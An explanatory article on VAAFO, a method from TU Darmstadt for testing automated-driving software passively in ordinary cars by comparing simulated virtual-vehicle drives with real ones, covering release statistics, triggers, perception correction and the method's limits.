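# VAAFO: Wachenfeld and Winner's method for testing automated driving passively in ordinary cars

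## The problem VAAFO was meant to ease

VAAFO, short for Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation, is a method for testing automated-driving software on public roads without letting the software drive. The software runs in a car driven by a person or by an automated system that already has approval. It receives the car's real sensor data but has no access to the steering or the brakes. It controls only a simulated car, and the method compares that car's drive with what happened on the road.

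Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner proposed VAAFO in 2015 at TU Darmstadt in Germany, where Winner was professor of automotive engineering and Wachenfeld a doctoral researcher. They introduced it in "Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation: A New Runtime Validation Method", a paper for a German workshop on driver assistance. Wachenfeld then gave it a short section, 5.3.2, in his doctoral thesis, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017). Winner, Wachenfeld and Phillip Junietz covered it again in "Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving", a chapter in *Automotive Systems Engineering II* (2018). A later Darmstadt thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), took up the approach under the name silent testing.

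VAAFO was meant to ease the difficulty of release, the decision that a vehicle or function is safe enough to be sold and used on public roads. Winner had been calling this difficulty the "approval trap" for some years before VAAFO existed.

### Why test driving cannot settle the matter before release

Manufacturers release today's cars based on tests with a person at the wheel. Test drivers show that they can control the car in a set of example situations, and everyone assumes that a person with a driving licence will cope with the situations nobody tested. Wachenfeld points out that a licence holder has covered tens of thousands of kilometres as a road user and has learned how people behave towards each other. No known test checks a machine for the same abilities. Once the driver no longer has to supervise, passing the example situations no longer shows that the car will cope with the others,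 and the fallback is to drive it a very long way and count its accidents.

How long a way depends on how accidents occur. Wachenfeld treats them as a Poisson process, the usual model for rare events that strike independently of one another. Imagine the road cut into pieces of a metre each. On every piece the car either has an accident or does not, with the same tiny probability. Over a great many pieces, the number of accidents $k$ follows the distribution

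$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^{k}}{k!}\,e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\frac{d}{SP}$$

where $d$ is the distance driven and $SP$, the "safety performance", is the average distance between two accidents of a given severity. The fit with real traffic is imperfect. Accidents cluster at certain places and times, so the test route has to resemble later use. The model also rules out software that learns from one accident and so changes the odds of the next. Wachenfeld concedes that the conditions may not hold completely and keeps the model because it is the simplest available. The alternatives need parameters that nobody can know before the cars are in traffic.

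The benchmark for automated driving is human driving. By Wachenfeld's figures, people in Germany drove 725.7 billion km in 2013 and had 3,131 fatal accidents, or one per 232 million km. If an automated car is exactly twice as safe, and it and a human-driven car each cover 464 million km, the automated car should have one fatal accident on average and the human-driven car two. But there is a 37% chance that the automated car has exactly one and a 14% chance that the human-driven car has none. Both happen in about one trial in twenty, making the safer car look more dangerous.

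To guard against such chance results, Wachenfeld allows an error probability of 5%, so a car no better than the benchmark may pass at most one time in twenty. A test without any accident must then cover three times the distance between accidents that it is meant to prove, since $e^{-3}$ is just under 0.05. If one accident happens, the test must cover 4.74 times that distance. A car that is safer than the benchmark can still fail, and the last column below, which follows from Wachenfeld's equations, shows how much safer it must be to have an even chance of passing.

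| Accidents allowed in the test | Test distance, as a multiple of the benchmark distance | Safety needed for a 50% chance of passing, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

A car exactly as safe as human drivers would fail the accident-free test 95% of the time. A car twice as safe would have to drive roughly ten benchmark distances, or 2.3 billion km for German roads as a whole, to have an even chance of demonstrating its safety. It would have five fatal accidents on average over that distance.

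Winner and colleagues give a larger estimate. They calculate that testing a car twice as safe as its benchmark could take up to 20 times the benchmark distance, or about 10 billion km for fatal accidents on the Autobahn. Two million cars would each have to drive 5,000 km on the Autobahn to cover that distance in a year. People often quote another figure, 6.62 billion km, from Wachenfeld and Winner's 2016 chapter "The Release of Autonomous Vehicles".

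The three numbers are compatible. The Autobahn is safer per kilometre than German roads in general (1.9 deaths per billion vehicle kilometres in 2013, against 4.6), so fatal accidents there are further apart and a proof takes more kilometres. The figure of 6.62 billion km is ten times the distance between fatal Autobahn accidents, 662 million km. Winner and colleagues use a factor of twenty instead of ten. They do not state what chance of passing they had in mind, but in the same Poisson model doubling the factor raises the car's chance from 50% to about 80%. Twenty times 662 million km is about 13 billion km, or 10 billion as a round order of magnitude.

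All of these distances are impractically long by the standards of current testing. Daimler drove 36 million test kilometres before it released the 2009 Mercedes E-Class, and 10 billion km is nearly 280 times as far. Counting accidents with injuries, which happen about fifty times as often as fatal ones, reduces the Autobahn distance to somewhat over 100 million km, but leaves the rate of fatal accidents unproved. Strictly speaking, a change to the system would also mean driving the whole distance again.

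A manufacturer's critics can't prove that its car is worse than the benchmark either. In a test with two accidents, again at 5% error, the car counts as worse only if it drove less than 0.355 benchmark distances, and as better only if it drove more than 6.3. Wachenfeld expects any affordable test of a reasonably good car to end between these limits, where neither conclusion is supported.

### The "dark matter" of road traffic

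If accidents are too rare to count, one can try counting something more frequent. Winner and colleagues start from the critical scenario, a stretch of driving in which some chosen measure of danger passes a threshold. The number of accidents is then a product:

$$n_{\text{accidents}} = n_{\text{critical}}\times\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that a critical scenario turns into an accident. The driver's habits and the surrounding traffic determine how many critical scenarios arise, and the skill of the driver and everyone else involved determines how many of them become accidents.

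Aviation and medicine have reporting systems for near misses, but road traffic relies on police accident records, which don't include critical scenarios that end without an accident. Winner and colleagues call these unrecorded scenarios "dark matter", and there must be many of them. Wachenfeld reports that in test cars, the first stage of an emergency braking system intervened once every 50,000 to 100,000 km. Such an intervention is only a rough proxy for a critical scenario, but it happens thousands of times as often as a fatal accident.

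With those scenarios on record, engineers could find out much earlier which of them an automated car gets into. They could also measure how often human drivers escape, and use that rate as the minimum for a machine. Automation complicates the sum, however, because it splits the product in two:

$$n_{\text{accidents}} = n_{\text{old}}\,\rho_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}\,\rho_{\text{new}}$$

Automated driving should make familiar critical scenarios, such as tailgating, rarer. But new kinds will appear, because machine perception works differently from human sight and other road users will react differently to a car that drives by the rules. Records of human accidents contain no information about these new scenarios, so testers have to observe how the automation itself handles real traffic.

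Winner and colleagues rightly describe their model as overly simplified. A single probability cannot cover every type of accident, the measure of danger is "initially arbitrary", and no valid measure had been found when they wrote. The equation is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a forecast.

Simulation would be cheaper than driving on real roads, but a simulated test is only as good as its models. A realistic radar simulation would have to divide the surroundings into surface elements the size of the radar's wavelength, about 4 mm, and store the reflective properties of each one in memory at every time step. The chapter described this as impossible at the time. A catalogue of test cases is also limited, because weather, road layout and the positions of other road users combine into more cases than anyone can run, and nobody can be sure that the selection includes the ones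 that matter. As a check, the chapter suggests counting surprises, or events outside the specification or the catalogue, per distance driven. This again requires driving on real roads, and the chapter names VAAFO as one way to collect surprises before the new function is in use.

### Release in small doses

Wachenfeld's solution was to give up on proving safety in advance and instead limit how much the cars may drive. Users take the risk voluntarily, so the thesis argues that they are owed an honest best-case and worst-case estimate of the car's safety. Because other people on the road never chose the risk, it also proposes capping the number of accidents that automated cars may be expected to cause.

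The cap is based on how much yearly accident counts scatter around their long-term trend, because an increase well within that scatter is undetectable. The fleet may drive only as far as it can while staying under the cap on a worst-case estimate, which assumes the cars are no safer than their record has already proved. As kilometres accumulate, the estimate becomes more precise and the distance limit is due for revision. If the cars are worse than human drivers, this also shows up in the data while the fleet is still small.

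Wachenfeld simulated 108 variants of this strategy for an automated Autobahn pilot, using German data from 2013. For a car 1.34 times as safe as the benchmark, the result depended almost entirely on the cap on fatal accidents per year. With a cap of 39, which was derived from the statistical scatter, safety was proven in the fourth year. With a cap of three, it was not proven within the 30 years of the simulation. With a cap of zero, fewer than 2,000 cars were on the road at the end. Under the cap of 39, cars with a tenth or a fifth of the benchmark's safety could be recognized as unsafe within half a year.

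Even if nobody can detect the increase, 39 fatal accidents matter to the people in them. Wachenfeld calls the question of how much harm from a machine is acceptable to those exposed to it unavoidable, but leaves it open. The thesis also identifies a more practical need. The strategy needs detailed road data about automated cars and the human drivers they are compared with, and much of that data did not exist. Wachenfeld's section on VAAFO is in the part of the thesis about collecting it.

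### Ways of collecting field data

Winner and colleagues sort the options by how much a car records and by whether people or software label the recording, marking the stretches worth studying. A car can record the entire drive for people or software to label later. Or it can save only the critical scenarios, in which case either a driver presses a button when something dangerous happens or software in the car decides on the spot what to save.

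Each option has drawbacks. Full recordings produce a lot of data to store and evaluate, and recording in customers' cars raises privacy questions. A button works only if the driver notices the danger, and a driver who has just braked hard may be too busy to press it.

With VAAFO, the car saves data automatically, without anyone having to press a button. It saves the data from the preceding seconds only when the simulated drive differs significantly from the real one, so most of an uneventful journey never needs storing.

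The chapter also ranks sources of such data by relevance. Data from the function under test come first, whether that function is active or emulated, followed by data from older automated vehicles and then data from manual driving. Manual driving is plentiful, and a car equipped for VAAFO can yield data on an emulated function while a person drives, even if the manufacturer has not yet enabled that function or the car's present hardware could not carry it out.

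## How VAAFO compares a simulated drive with the real one

During a VAAFO test, the software under test and the real driver (whoever or whatever controls the physical car) respond to the same traffic. Cheng Wang's *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* describes them as deciding simultaneously but independently. The software's steering and braking commands go to the virtual vehicle, a computer model of the car. The test does not change how the real car drives, so it adds no danger.

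This arrangement uses simulation only where it works well. In *Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving*, Winner and colleagues rate models of vehicle dynamics highly, and manufacturers already use such models to get electronic stability control approved. They doubt simulations of radar, cameras and other road users, and VAAFO takes all of these from the real road. It simulates only how the car would have moved if its steering and brakes had obeyed the software.

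### Restarting the simulation

The trouble is that the two cars soon part company. Say both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the software brakes at 2 m/s² and the real driver holds the same speed. These figures, like all the others in this example, are illustrative. After $t$ seconds the distance between the cars is

$$\Delta x=\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^{2}=\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot t^{2}=t^{2}\ \text{metres}$$

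which makes 1 m after one second, 9 m after three and 25 m after five. If the simulation simply ran on, the virtual vehicle would come to a stop after 15 seconds, 225 m behind the real car. After a minute the real car would be more than 1.5 km further up the road, and its sensors would provide no information about the place where the virtual vehicle was standing.

Wachenfeld and Winner's remedy was to restart the simulation constantly. Each restart puts a virtual vehicle where the real car is, at the real car's speed. Wang's thesis described this with two parameters. The lifetime is how long each virtual vehicle runs before the system discards it, and the birth cycle is the interval between starts. With a lifetime of 5 s and a birth cycle of 1 s, five virtual vehicles run at once. If the software brakes identically in all five, they are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 m behind the real car when the oldest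 reaches the end of its lifetime.

Running one virtual vehicle at a time would need less computing but would miss some of the software's mistakes, because each new virtual vehicle starts with the effects of whatever the real driver has just done. If the software overlooks a stationary car and the driver brakes for it, a virtual vehicle that started before the braking continues at full speed and exposes the mistake. One that starts two seconds into the braking begins at a speed the driver, not the software, has reduced, so part of the danger is already gone. Without overlap, a hazard that appeared half a second before the end of a virtual vehicle's lifetime would be simulated for only half a second before the restart removed the difference between the simulated and real drives.

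Because the simulations overlap, the newest virtual vehicle is at most one birth cycle old when a hazard appears, so it has at least the lifetime minus one birth cycle left to run. With a 5 s lifetime and a 1 s birth cycle, that is 4 s. Halving the birth cycle to 0.5 s would raise this only to 4.5 s and would double the number of simulations to ten.

The lifetime is harder to choose. With a lifetime of one second, the cars in the example would never be more than a metre apart, but most mistakes would not have time to cause trouble. Doubling the lifetime from five seconds to ten would quadruple the largest distance, to 100 m. At that distance, the real car's sensor data may be a poor guide to what the virtual vehicle would have met. Other road users would also have had plenty of time to react to the virtual vehicle if it had really been there.

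### The surroundings as measured from the virtual vehicle

Even a few metres of separation cause a problem. The car's sensors measure where other objects are relative to the real car, and these measurements are wrong for the virtual vehicle as soon as its position, speed or heading differs. Wang's thesis deals with this through a coordinate transformation. For a flat road, the textbook form of such a transformation is

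$$\mathbf{r}_V=R(\theta_V)^{\mathsf T}\left[\mathbf{x}_R+R(\theta_R)\,\mathbf{r}_R-\mathbf{x}_V\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_R$ is the position of an object measured from the real car, and $\mathbf{r}_V$ is its position measured from the virtual vehicle. The positions of the two cars on a common map are $\mathbf{x}_R$ and $\mathbf{x}_V$, their headings are $\theta_R$ and $\theta_V$, and $R$ is the matrix that rotates a vector by the given angle. The first two terms in the bracket place the object on the map. Subtracting $\mathbf{x}_V$ and rotating back gives $\mathbf{r}_V$. Relative speeds need a similar correction.

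On a straight road, with both cars pointing the same way, this amounts to adding the distance between them to the measured gap. If a lorry starts 60 m ahead in the same lane and drives at a steady 20 m/s, the real car's radar measures a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s after three seconds. The virtual vehicle is 9 m further back and has slowed to 24 m/s, so the software needs to receive a gap of 39 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s. If it received the raw measurements, it would brake for a lorry that seemed too close and seemed to be approaching too fast.

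The transformation works on objects that the car's perception software has detected and located. It can't produce the camera image that the virtual vehicle would have recorded from 9 m further back, or add a motorcycle that the lorry hid from the real car's sensors. These limits are another reason to keep lifetimes short.

### What counts as a discrepancy

VAAFO compares the simulated and real drives after the real car's sensors have detected what the traffic did next. The chapter by Winner and colleagues gives no threshold for the "significant discrepancies" that trigger a recording.

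Wang and Winner later proposed a more definite rule, summarized in *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021). At each moment, the system compares the car's position on the path the software planned with its position on the real path. If the two differ by more than a threshold, that stretch of driving counts as potentially critical. With a threshold of 4 m, the braking example would qualify after two seconds.

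A difference in position is easy to compute but crude. Being 25 m further back on an empty Autobahn is harmless, while being half a metre further to the side can matter a great deal next to a lorry. The difference also doesn't show which of the two cars was in danger. The system needs a separate measure for that. According to the literature review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), the simplest is whether a collision occurred.

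Winner, Xiong and Wang (2021), in *Reduction of Uncertainties for Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Under Parallel Simulations*, use two finer measures. One is the inverse of the time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds:

$$\frac{1}{TTC}=\frac{\text{closing speed}}{\text{gap}}$$

A higher value means more danger. The inverse is more convenient than the time itself because the time becomes infinite when the gap stops shrinking. The values for the lorry example are as follows.

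| Time | Distance between the two cars | Real car: gap to lorry | Real car: 1/TTC | Virtual vehicle: gap to lorry | Virtual vehicle: 1/TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 60 m | 0.17 per s | 60 m | 0.17 per s |
| 1 s | 1 m | 50 m | 0.20 per s | 51 m | 0.16 per s |
| 3 s | 9 m | 30 m | 0.33 per s | 39 m | 0.10 per s |
| 5 s | 25 m | 10 m | 1.00 per s | 35 m | 0 per s |

After five seconds, the virtual vehicle is following the lorry at the same speed with a gap of 35 m, while the real car is one second from a collision. The real driver may be about to change lanes or may not be paying attention. In either case, the two drives differ greatly even though the software has done nothing dangerous, at least with respect to the lorry.

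The second measure is the remaining lateral distance, the room left to the side. Time to collision is not very useful when one vehicle passes another in the next lane, because the gap along the road shrinks to zero even though they never touch.

### Correcting what the car first perceived

A discrepancy can also come from a perception error. A radar echo from a sign gantry may look like an obstacle, so the software brakes while the driver, who sees an empty road, does not. Before judging the software's driving, the system has to find out what was really there. In Weber and colleagues' version, it corrects the world model, the car's internal record of the objects around it, for potentially critical stretches of the drive. It can do this in the car or later on another computer, before assessing the danger.

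Later sensor data make this correction possible. Winner, Xiong and Wang do it offline and separate uncertainty about whether an object existed from uncertainty about its position and motion.

To estimate whether a detected object exists, they use a tracker called Joint Integrated Probabilistic Data Association. A tracker links detections from successive moments into the path of one object. This type weighs the possible matches between detections and objects by their probability, rather than choosing a single match, and keeps a running probability that each object is real. That probability falls for an echo that vanishes as the car gets closer, and rises for a pedestrian whom the sensors first picked up as a faint signal. Processing the data in retrospect lets them apply this later knowledge to the earlier moments when the software had to decide.

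For position and speed, they use a Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother. An ordinary filter estimates an object's state at each moment from the measurements up to that moment. The smoother then goes through the recording backwards and revises each estimate in the light of what came after:

$$\hat{x}_{k|N}=\hat{x}_{k|k}+G_k\left(\hat{x}_{k+1|N}-\hat{x}_{k+1|k}\right)$$

In this standard form, $\hat{x}_{k|k}$ is the original estimate for time step $k$, $\hat{x}_{k+1|k}$ is the prediction made from it for the next step, and $\hat{x}_{k+1|N}$ is the estimate for that next step using all $N$ steps of data. The bracket is therefore the error in the prediction, and the gain $G_k$ sets how much of that error is used to correct the estimate for step $k$. If the radar first put the lorry at 60 m, but all the later measurements fit a lorry that started at 57 m, the smoother moves the first estimate towards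 57 m. The paper uses the "unscented" variant, which runs a small set of sample states through the model so that it can handle motion that no linear equation describes.

VAAFO leaves the simulated drive unchanged and assesses it against the corrected record of the surroundings. The software controlled the virtual vehicle using what the car perceived at the time, including any errors. If the software drove on because it had not yet detected a pedestrian, the corrected record includes the pedestrian and shows the near miss. The record still lacks any object that the sensors never detected.

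### Triggers and the ring buffer

The drawback of assessing danger offline is that the car has to save every stretch in which the two paths differ enough, and many of these will turn out to be as harmless as the braking example. Wang's thesis moves the assessment into the car, as does *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022), which is aimed at customers' cars. The system assesses the virtual vehicle's safety during the drive, and triggers determine what to save.

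Wang developed a criticality index to provide the number that a trigger needs. On a web page about this research, *Verification and validation*, Wang objects that existing measures either work only in post-processing or consider only movement along the road. A measure for use in the car must be quick to compute and cover swerving as well as braking.

Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, proposed a measure that starts from acceleration. The simplest quantity of this general kind is the constant braking that a car needs to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that keeps its speed:

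$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{(\text{closing speed})^{2}}{2\times\text{gap}}$$

In the lorry example, the real car would need to decelerate at 5 m/s² after five seconds, which is hard braking. The virtual vehicle would need to decelerate at only 0.2 m/s² after three seconds and not at all after five. But this formula assumes that braking is the only way to avoid a collision. A driver 10 m behind a lorry is in less danger with a free lane alongside than with no room to steer away, and Wang's metric accounts for various evasive manoeuvres.

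A trigger fires after the decision that caused the danger, so the chapter by Winner and colleagues included a ring buffer, which keeps the most recent part of the drive by continually overwriting its oldest data. Developing a suitable buffer was one of the research tasks in Wang's thesis. The buffer must cover at least the simulation's lifetime. If the danger appears only at the end of a five-second simulation, the buffer has to reach back at least five seconds to include the software's first decision, and further if engineers want to see how the situation arose.

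Judging in the car also allows less hindsight than an offline analysis, which can use every measurement in the recording to correct the world model. The car has to decide what to save before the buffer overwrites the data, so it may save a stretch because of an echo that would be ruled out in a later analysis. This error is less serious than missing a scenario, because engineers can discard a false alarm but can't recover a scenario that the car never saved.

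Wang built the method as a modular framework, and later work on silent testing does not always use a complete virtual vehicle. Wang's web page defines silent testing as running "partial functions or capabilities" in the background. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, applied silent testing to an algorithm that only detects lane markings. They also loosened the rule that a virtual vehicle starts in exactly the real car's state, and ran several virtual vehicles at once from different initial states. In the lorry example, one might start at 30 m/s and another at 33 m/s, so a single real encounter tests the software in several versions of the same situation.

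### From a saved scenario to the test catalogue

Engineers most want to find the scenarios that nobody thought of. ISO 21448, the standard on dangers that arise when a system works as designed but its design falls short, sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. A recording from VAAFO can move a scenario from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, so that engineers can test for it deliberately.

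*Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving* suggests adding such a scenario to the test catalogue either whole or broken down by the cause of failure. The breakdown uses five levels that accident researchers developed for human drivers: access to information, reception, processing, decision and action. If a parked van hid a child from the sensors, the failure is one of access. If the sensors registered the child but the software classified the signal as noise, the failure is one of processing, and testing the perception software may be enough to check the repair. VAAFO tests the first four levels with real data, at least while the two cars are close together. The fifth, action, depends on the vehicle model because the real brakes and steering never carry out the software's commands.

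Winner and colleagues expect later test drives to produce fewer surprises per kilometre as the catalogue grows. But the catalogue is specific to the software that produced it. Weber and colleagues point out that a different automated system, or the same one with different settings, would depart from the real driver's path in other places and so fill the catalogue with other scenarios.

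## What the comparison can and cannot show about safety

Suppose a car equipped for VAAFO covers a million kilometres and none of its virtual vehicles hits anything. It is tempting to conclude that the software would have driven those kilometres safely, and so is safe to release. That conclusion needs five premises:

- The virtual vehicle received the sensor data it would have received as a real car.
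- Other road users behaved as they would have behaved around it.
- The traffic that a human driver met resembles the traffic that the software would meet.
- The triggers saved every serious error.
- Kilometres during which the software controlled nothing count towards a statistical proof.

VAAFO is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none, because one accurate recording of the software overlooking a cyclist is enough to reveal a fault. It doesn't matter how typical the traffic was or how many other errors the triggers missed.

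### What the virtual vehicle would have seen

Winner and colleagues sort test tools by whether the car and its surroundings are real, artificial or virtual. They rule out directly combining a virtual system with a real one, since a real radar cannot sense a virtual environment. A virtual car, in turn, has no sensors on a real road. VAAFO uses the real car's sensors instead, so the software always works with a view from a slightly different position than the virtual car's.

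Using the real car's sensor data for the virtual vehicle can make the software look better than it is. Suppose the corner of a parked van is 20 m ahead of the real car and 2 m to its right, and a child stands 5 m beyond the corner, 2.4 m to the right of the car's line. The real car's line of sight to the child clears the van by 8 cm, but the van would block the view from a virtual vehicle 9 m further back. The coordinate transformation still gives the software the child's position, so it brakes for a child it could not have detected from the virtual vehicle's position.

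Different sensors cause a further mismatch. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ways to shorten the road tests manufacturers use to estimate the risk left in a finished system. One is to replay recorded sensor data to new software, which they accept when only the software has changed and the replay has been validated. If the sensors change, they see no established way to avoid a new road test, because resolution and mounting position affect what a sensor detects, and even the test car's vibration can affect the measurements.

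For the same reason, VAAFO results apply only to the sensors that collected the data. It is plausible to test a function in a car that lacks a suitable steering actuator, but not in one that lacks a sensor the function needs. Small mismatches remain even with identical sensors. For example, hard braking dips the front of a car and tilts its camera, but if the virtual vehicle brakes hard and the real driver doesn't, the camera supplying the virtual vehicle stays level.

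### Traffic that cannot react

In an open-loop test, engineers judge the software's outputs against a fixed recording, while in a closed-loop test the outputs change what happens next. VAAFO is closed-loop for the virtual vehicle's own movement. If the software brakes, the virtual vehicle slows down and the software receives a larger gap to the car ahead as input. The test remains open-loop for other road users, who follow the paths they took on the road, where they were reacting to the real car.

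The resulting problem is easiest to see when the software brakes and the real driver does not. Imagine the real car travelling at 30 m/s with another car 36 m behind it at the same speed. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) The software mistakes a sign gantry for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s², which is emergency braking. The driver behind sees no brake lights, because the real car hasn't braked, and carries on at 30 m/s. In the simulation, the recorded car reaches the virtual vehicle after

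$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 36}{8}}=3\ \text{s}$$

and hits it with a speed difference of 24 m/s, or 86 km/h.

On a real road, the driver behind would have seen the brake lights. If that driver brakes equally hard after a reaction time $t_r$, the two braking distances cancel out, and the following car stops in time if the original gap was larger than $30\times t_r$ metres. The outcome depends on the reaction time:

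| Behaviour of the car behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Continues as recorded | Collision after 3 s, speed difference 86 km/h |
| Brakes after 1.5 s | Collision after 3.75 s, speed difference 43 km/h |
| Brakes after 1 s | Stops 6 m short |

Engineers can't tell from the recording which of these would have happened. If they dismiss every collision from behind as an artefact, they miss a real fault here, because the software braked unnecessarily. But counting this collision as a crash at 86 km/h exaggerates the danger and gives developers a reason to make the software brake less readily.

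It makes more sense to count the needless braking and work out separately how often it would cause harm. ISO 21448 uses false alarms from automatic emergency braking as an example. In its simplest version, needless braking may be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. This is strict, because most needless braking does not end in a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe a refinement from the same standard:

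$$A_H=P(S|C)\;P(C|E)\;P(E|HB)\;R_{HB}$$

$A_H$ is the acceptable rate of harm and $R_{HB}$ is the acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour, here needless braking. $P(E|HB)$ is the probability that the circumstances make the braking dangerous, for example because another car is close behind. $P(C|E)$ is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and $P(S|C)$ is the probability that the result is as severe as the harm in question. If these probabilities were 1/5, 1/10 and 1/2, one needless braking in a hundred would cause such harm, so the acceptable rate of needless braking would be a hundred times the acceptable rate of harm.

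VAAFO could measure how often the software brakes needlessly and, with rear-facing sensors, how often another car is close behind. Evidence on how well drivers react would have to come from elsewhere. Betschinske and colleagues also warn that the probabilities can depend on the system, especially if it drives continuously and so influences the situations it gets into.

The simulation can also miss danger because recorded road users don't react to what the software does. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb because the real driver keeps going, while the software slows down and then speeds up again. If the car had actually done this, the pedestrian might have stepped out, expecting it to give way. The simulation keeps the pedestrian on the kerb, as recorded, and so registers no danger.

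A lifetime of about one second would avoid most of these problems, but it would end the braking example two seconds before the collision. Simulated road users that can react could replace the recorded ones, but this would bring back the weak models that VAAFO was supposed to avoid. Winner and colleagues also think that, before tests on real roads, no one can determine exactly how people will change their driving around automated cars.

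### Manual driving as a stand-in

Winner and colleagues put manual driving last in their ranking of field data. One reason is that the driver's habits determine which situations arise. In the basic version of VAAFO, every virtual vehicle starts with the speed, lane and following distance that the real driver chose. If the software tended to linger beside lorries, it would rarely do so in a test with a driver who always overtakes them quickly. The virtual vehicle might start to linger, but the system would discard it a few seconds later and start another from the real car's position.

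Statistics can correct part of this mismatch. Importance sampling, which Betschinske and colleagues discuss for test routes that deliberately provoke errors, weights each observation by how common it is in the traffic of interest relative to the test. For VAAFO, the weight of a situation $x$ would be

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{automated}}(x)}{p_{\text{manual}}(x)}$$

If close following made up 20% of manual driving but only 2% of automated driving, importance sampling would give each close-following scenario a weight of 0.1 (2% divided by 20%). The correction fails for situations that occur only in automated driving, because their share of manual driving is zero and the weight would require dividing by it. These situations include some of the new kinds of critical scenario that Winner and colleagues expect automation to create. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used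 importance sampling, and they see the number of parameters needed to describe a route as a major obstacle.

If an approved automated system drives the car, the starting situations should be closer to those the new software would create. Testers could also observe how other road users behave around an automated car, at least one that drives like the approved system. Such data are scarcer than data from manual driving.

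Winner and colleagues mention cost and privacy as limits on other ways of recording, and both also apply to VAAFO in customers' cars. The car needs enough computing power to run several virtual vehicles at once. Although the car saves only short recordings, these can still show where the customer was and who else was on the road.

### Errors that the triggers miss

The type of trigger affects which errors go unnoticed. If the software and the driver both overlook a cyclist and drive on, a trigger that compares the positions of the real and virtual cars doesn't fire. A trigger based on danger can still fire if the sensors detected the cyclist at some point. If the sensors never detect the cyclist but the driver brakes, the danger measure stays low because the system has no record of the cyclist, but the difference between the cars' positions shows that something is wrong. A system that uses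 both triggers catches more errors, but it still misses a cyclist whom neither the sensors nor the driver noticed, and any error whose consequences take longer to develop than the virtual vehicle's lifetime.

The Darmstadt tests show that the method can find dangerous scenarios. In 2022, Wang and colleagues demonstrated their in-car version on two simulated cases and one from real driving. They concluded that the method could assess safety during the drive and discover critical scenarios, including unknown ones.

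Three cases are enough to show that the parts work together, but too few to estimate reliably how many dangers the triggers would miss. Even if the triggers worked perfectly in all three, and the cases were a random sample of dangers, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, since triggers with that rate would still catch all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). To show a detection rate of at least 99% with the same 5% chance of error, the triggers would have to catch about 300 dangers in a row. Those dangers would also need to be representative, which is difficult to arrange when the purpose is to find dangers that nobody has thought of.

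In a 2024 test of lane-marking detection, Wang and colleagues used adversarial images, which they made by altering images from an existing dataset to mislead the algorithm. Their evaluation measures identified corner cases, the unusual inputs on which the algorithm has trouble. This is useful evidence about the measures, because the altered images produce many errors to find, but it is little evidence of how often the algorithm would fail on an ordinary drive.

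The same paper reports field experiments in which pedestrians crossed the road in front of the car, in scenarios of varying criticality. Running several virtual vehicles from different starting states widened the range of situations tested and exposed unsafe scenarios that a single virtual vehicle might have missed, especially those prone to false positives, where the software perceives objects that aren't there. This is plausibly because a false object that lasts half a second may make a fast virtual vehicle brake hard but disappear before a slower one needs to brake.

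The varied starting states also partly solve the problem of manual driving, because the software no longer has to begin at the speed a person chose. But they move the virtual vehicle away from the real car from the start, which makes the sensor view taken from the real car less accurate and other people's recorded reactions less believable.

The tests went beyond pedestrian crossings. Wang's web page *Verification and validation* mentions demonstrations in urban and highway scenarios. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, made the method's coverage its last research question and used simulations and real-world tests to work out where the method applies. It then used the coverage and limits to place VAAFO in "the whole family of approaches" to safety validation. VAAFO thus complements other methods rather than replacing them.

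### Do passive kilometres count?

If passive kilometres counted in full, the distances needed for a statistical proof would no longer be much of an obstacle, since customers' cars could cover them in everyday use. But the proof relies on counting accidents, and a virtual collision is not the same as an accident. Let $q$ be the share of the software's would-be accidents that show up as virtual collisions, and $s$ the number of spurious virtual collisions per kilometre. Over a distance $d$, the expected number of virtual collisions is

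$$\lambda_{\text{virtual}}=d\left(\frac{q}{SP}+s\right)$$

where $SP$ is again the average distance between accidents. If there are no spurious collisions, a passive test without any collision has to cover $3/q$ benchmark distances instead of three. With $q=1/4$, that makes twelve.

Customers' cars could cover the extra distance, but spurious collisions are a bigger problem. A test of three times the benchmark distance for fatal accidents in Germany would be about 700 million km long. If frozen traffic produced one spurious collision per million kilometres, the test would contain about 700 of them even if the software were perfect. Engineers would have to rule out all 700 without dismissing any real collisions.

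Wachenfeld's thesis has a section on a "test translation factor" just before the one on VAAFO. For passive kilometres to count, a factor of this kind would have to serve as $q$, converting test distance into an equivalent distance of real use. It would support the last premise only if someone could measure it. The direct way is to let the same software drive and compare its accidents with its virtual collisions. But by the time there were enough real accidents for a reliable comparison, they would provide most of the statistical evidence on their own. Engineers could instead take the factor from an earlier version of the software, but Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour considerably.

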